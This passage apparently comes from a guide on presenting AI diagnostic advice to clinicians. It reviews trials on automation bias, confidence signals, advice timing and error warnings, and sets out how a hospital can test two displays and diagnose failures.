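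In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 physicians trained in using AI to work through six written cases with or without a traffic-light colour signal beside ChatGPT's recommendations. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, an earlier trial, found that physicians scored 73% when given advice with such errors and 85% when given error-free advice.

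The traffic light came with a numerical rating, averaged from three language models, and with ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests. According to the trial's registration (NCT07328815) by Lahore University of Management Sciences, red meant the rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant it was at or above that level, and green meant it was 100%. Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

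This is encouraging, but the average combines cases where the advice was right with cases where it was wrong. Suppose the signals raised scores by 20 points when the advice was wrong and lowered them by 5 points when it was right. With half the advice wrong, as in this trial, the average gain would be 7.5 points. In a hospital where 10% of the advice was wrong, the same effects would lower the average score by 2.5 points. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the colours from that of the numbers beside them.

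Showing a recommendation in red when its confidence is below the program's usual accuracy could encourage conservatism bias. If the usual accuracy were 90%, a recommendation rated 85% would appear in red, although it would probably be right. A hospital that wants colours should reserve red for advice that is more often wrong than right when it contradicts the user. Until better evidence exists, a plain percentage or frequency from local records is the safer starting point, with colour as an addition.

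### With the case, or after the user's answer

Kokje and colleagues also tested when advice should appear. In one experiment, 86 people judged 40 pairs of faces without advice and 40 with the AI's verdict beside the faces. For another 40, they answered first and saw the verdict only if it differed from their answer. The AI was right about 92.5% of the pairs. The table gives errors as a share of all decisions.

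| | Advice beside the faces | Advice only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected correct advice | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 2.12% | 0.90% |
| Made the same mistake as the AI, so saw no advice | – | 1.92% |
| All errors | 7.70% | 6.83% |

People shared the AI's mistakes more often when they saw advice only on disagreement (2.82%) than under the other method (2.12%). The second row makes showing advice only on disagreement appear to reduce both biases because the 2.12% includes people who would have made the AI's mistake without seeing its verdict. When advice is shown only on disagreement, those people are counted in the third row instead. This method did reduce the other kind of error, but the difference in total errors was not statistically significant.

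Answering first did not stop people from benefiting from correct advice. They kept a wrong answer against correct advice 41% of the time and gave up a right answer after wrong advice 16% of the time. But the AI was wrong about only nine of the 120 pairs, so the figures for wrong advice are uncertain. Perhaps a message that appears only when something may be wrong prompts people to look again.

The danger in a hospital is that a doctor may take the absence of a message as confirmation. If a poor X-ray leads the doctor and the program to the same wrong diagnosis, no message appears and nobody looks again. The program could also alert the doctor when their diagnoses match but its confidence is low, which might catch some of these shared mistakes. The face experiment did not test this kind of alert.

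Showing help only on request has a similar drawback. In another experiment by Kokje and colleagues, 80 people could request the AI's verdict and did so for 27% of the pairs. When the AI was right, they did slightly worse than when they always saw its verdict. When it was wrong, they did somewhat better, though that difference could be due to chance. Overall accuracy was about the same. People also rarely asked for similarity scores when these were optional (13% of pairs), and seemed to do so mainly when they already doubted the verdict. A confidence score meant to help users judge advice should therefore appear with the advice, without users having to request it.

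For most diagnostic work, the hospital should ask for the user's answer first and then show the advice and its confidence together. This gives the user a chance to catch the program's mistakes and lets the hospital measure both biases. But it takes time, which may be hard to justify if the program is far more accurate than its users.

### Whether warnings help

A warning that the AI makes mistakes is easier to add than a new display. Vicente and Matute (2026, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*) tested such warnings in three experiments, with the imaginary tissue samples from Vicente and colleagues' study of medical students. The AI was again wrong about ten of the 60 samples. The table shows how often people misclassified those ten samples with the AI's advice on the screen.

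| Experiment | Warning | Errors with warning | Errors without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | "20% of the recommendations … are wrong" | 13% | 29% |
| 2 (198 adults) | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | about 30% |
| 3 (243 adults) | Same as in experiment 2 | 32% | 35% |

In the first experiment, another group read that 80% of the recommendations were correct. This group made errors on 20% of the samples. Vicente and Matute conclude that stating the risk of error works better than stating the accuracy, but the difference between those two groups was not statistically significant. The third experiment repeated the second and added a group without AI. This time, the warning made almost no difference while the advice was on the screen. The group without AI made errors on only 4% of these samples. After the AI was switched off, warned participants had an error rate of 15%, compared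 with 24% for unwarned participants.

The task was so easy that these experiments provide little evidence about whether warnings make people reject correct advice. The best evidence comes from one kind of sample in the third experiment, which people without AI misclassified 13% of the time. With correct advice, the error rate was 3% without a warning and 5% with one, a difference too small to mean much. In the city-photograph experiment, however, the warning about overconfidence made people accept correct advice less often. A warning that applies equally to all advice doesn't help users decide which advice to doubt, so a hospital should not rely on one to fix a poor display.

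### How to test two displays on the same cases

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) provide a good model for a test in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 written questions each. For each question, the physician answered, read a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and then gave a final answer. In 171 of the 736 decisions (23%), the physician was wrong at first and the advice was right, and physicians accepted the advice in 110 of these (64%). In another 48, the physician was right at first and the advice was wrong, and physicians kept the right answer in 31 of these (65%).

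There was a large trade-off that the averages did not show. When physicians thought that at least one source supported the advice, they accepted 77% of the correct advice that could help them, compared with 34% when they thought none did. But they also kept only 35% of their right answers when wrong advice contradicted them, compared with 92%. Physicians may have judged a source to be supportive because the answer had already convinced them, so this does not prove that the sources caused the difference. A test of displays can avoid that problem by randomly assigning what each user sees.

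The hospital should start with a pool of at least 200 past cases with reliable diagnoses. The cases should be typical of its patients and include real mistakes by the program. Each user reads a random selection of them in random order. Half of the users see one display and half see the other, with the same advice on the same cases. No user should see both, because the income experiment suggests that a display may keep affecting users' confidence after it is removed. If the hospital has not yet decided whether to show confidence, one of the two displays should be the advice alone.

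For each case, the software records the user's first answer and confidence, shows the advice, then records the final answer and the time taken. Users get no feedback during the test. The hospital then compares how often users rejected correct advice after a wrong first answer and how often they gave up a right first answer after wrong advice. It should also compare both rates at each level of confidence.

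The number of cases depends on the size of the difference that matters. Suppose users reject 60% of correct advice with the present display, and the hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 45%. With p₁ and p₂ for the two rates and p̄ for their average, the standard formula is:

Qualifying cases per display = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

This gives 173 cases per display in which the user starts with a wrong answer and receives correct advice. If 15% of all cases are of this kind, each display must be tested on about 1,150 cases. If the share is 23%, as Chanda and colleagues found, about 750 would be enough.

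Those totals hold only if every decision is independent, but some users reject advice more than others. The hospital therefore multiplies the number of qualifying cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of qualifying cases per user and ρ measures how alike one user's decisions are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If each user reads 40 cases, about six will qualify. With a ρ of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5, so each display needs about 260 qualifying cases, which requires about 1,730 cases in all and 44 users. A small pilot can provide rough values for ρ and for the share of cases that qualify.

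A test of this size may still miss a rise in automation bias. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, the first answer was right and the advice was wrong in only 6.5% of decisions. At that rate, 1,730 cases would include about 112 such decisions. With that number, the hospital could measure the difference between displays only to within about 13 percentage points, and less precisely after allowing for repeated answers. The hospital can add cases in which the program was wrong, as long as both groups see the same number of them and it later adjusts the results to the usual mix of cases.

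Suppose that with the new display, users reject correct advice 45% of the time instead of 60%, but give up right answers 30% of the time instead of 20%. If 1,000 ordinary cases include 150 in which only the advice is right and 65 in which only the user's first answer is right, users would correct about 22 more wrong diagnoses and lose about 6 more right ones. The new display would be better unless the lost diagnoses were, on average, about three and a half times as harmful to get wrong as the corrected ones. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* likewise recommends that researchers study whether clinicians trust advice when it deserves trust, instead of trying to increase trust in general.

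### Signs of failure and what to change

The hospital can often find the cause of a failure by comparing the results at each confidence level.

| Sign | Likely cause | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Users reject low-confidence advice that is usually right when it contradicts them | The program is underconfident | Recalibrate it on local cases |
| Users reject low-confidence advice that is usually wrong when it contradicts them | Users are judging the advice sensibly | Keep the display, and consider withholding advice at that level |
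| Users reject correct advice equally often at every confidence level | Users ignore or misunderstand the score | Try frequencies, and let users practise with feedback |
| Users give up right answers mainly after high-confidence advice | The program is overconfident, or the top level covers too much | Recalibrate it, or reserve the top level for advice with a better record |
| Users reject less correct advice but also accept more wrong advice | The display makes all advice more persuasive | Compare the harms, and look for scores that better separate right advice from wrong |
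| Users and the program often make the same mistake, and nobody looks again | Advice appears only on disagreement | Alert users when the program agrees with low confidence |
| Users' confidence in their first answers drifts towards the program's | Users are borrowing its confidence | Give users regular feedback on their own accuracy |
| Users take longer but are no more accurate | The score adds work without helping | Simplify the display or remove it |
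| Accuracy at a given confidence level changes after a software update | The update has changed what the scores mean | Recalibrate the program and repeat the test |
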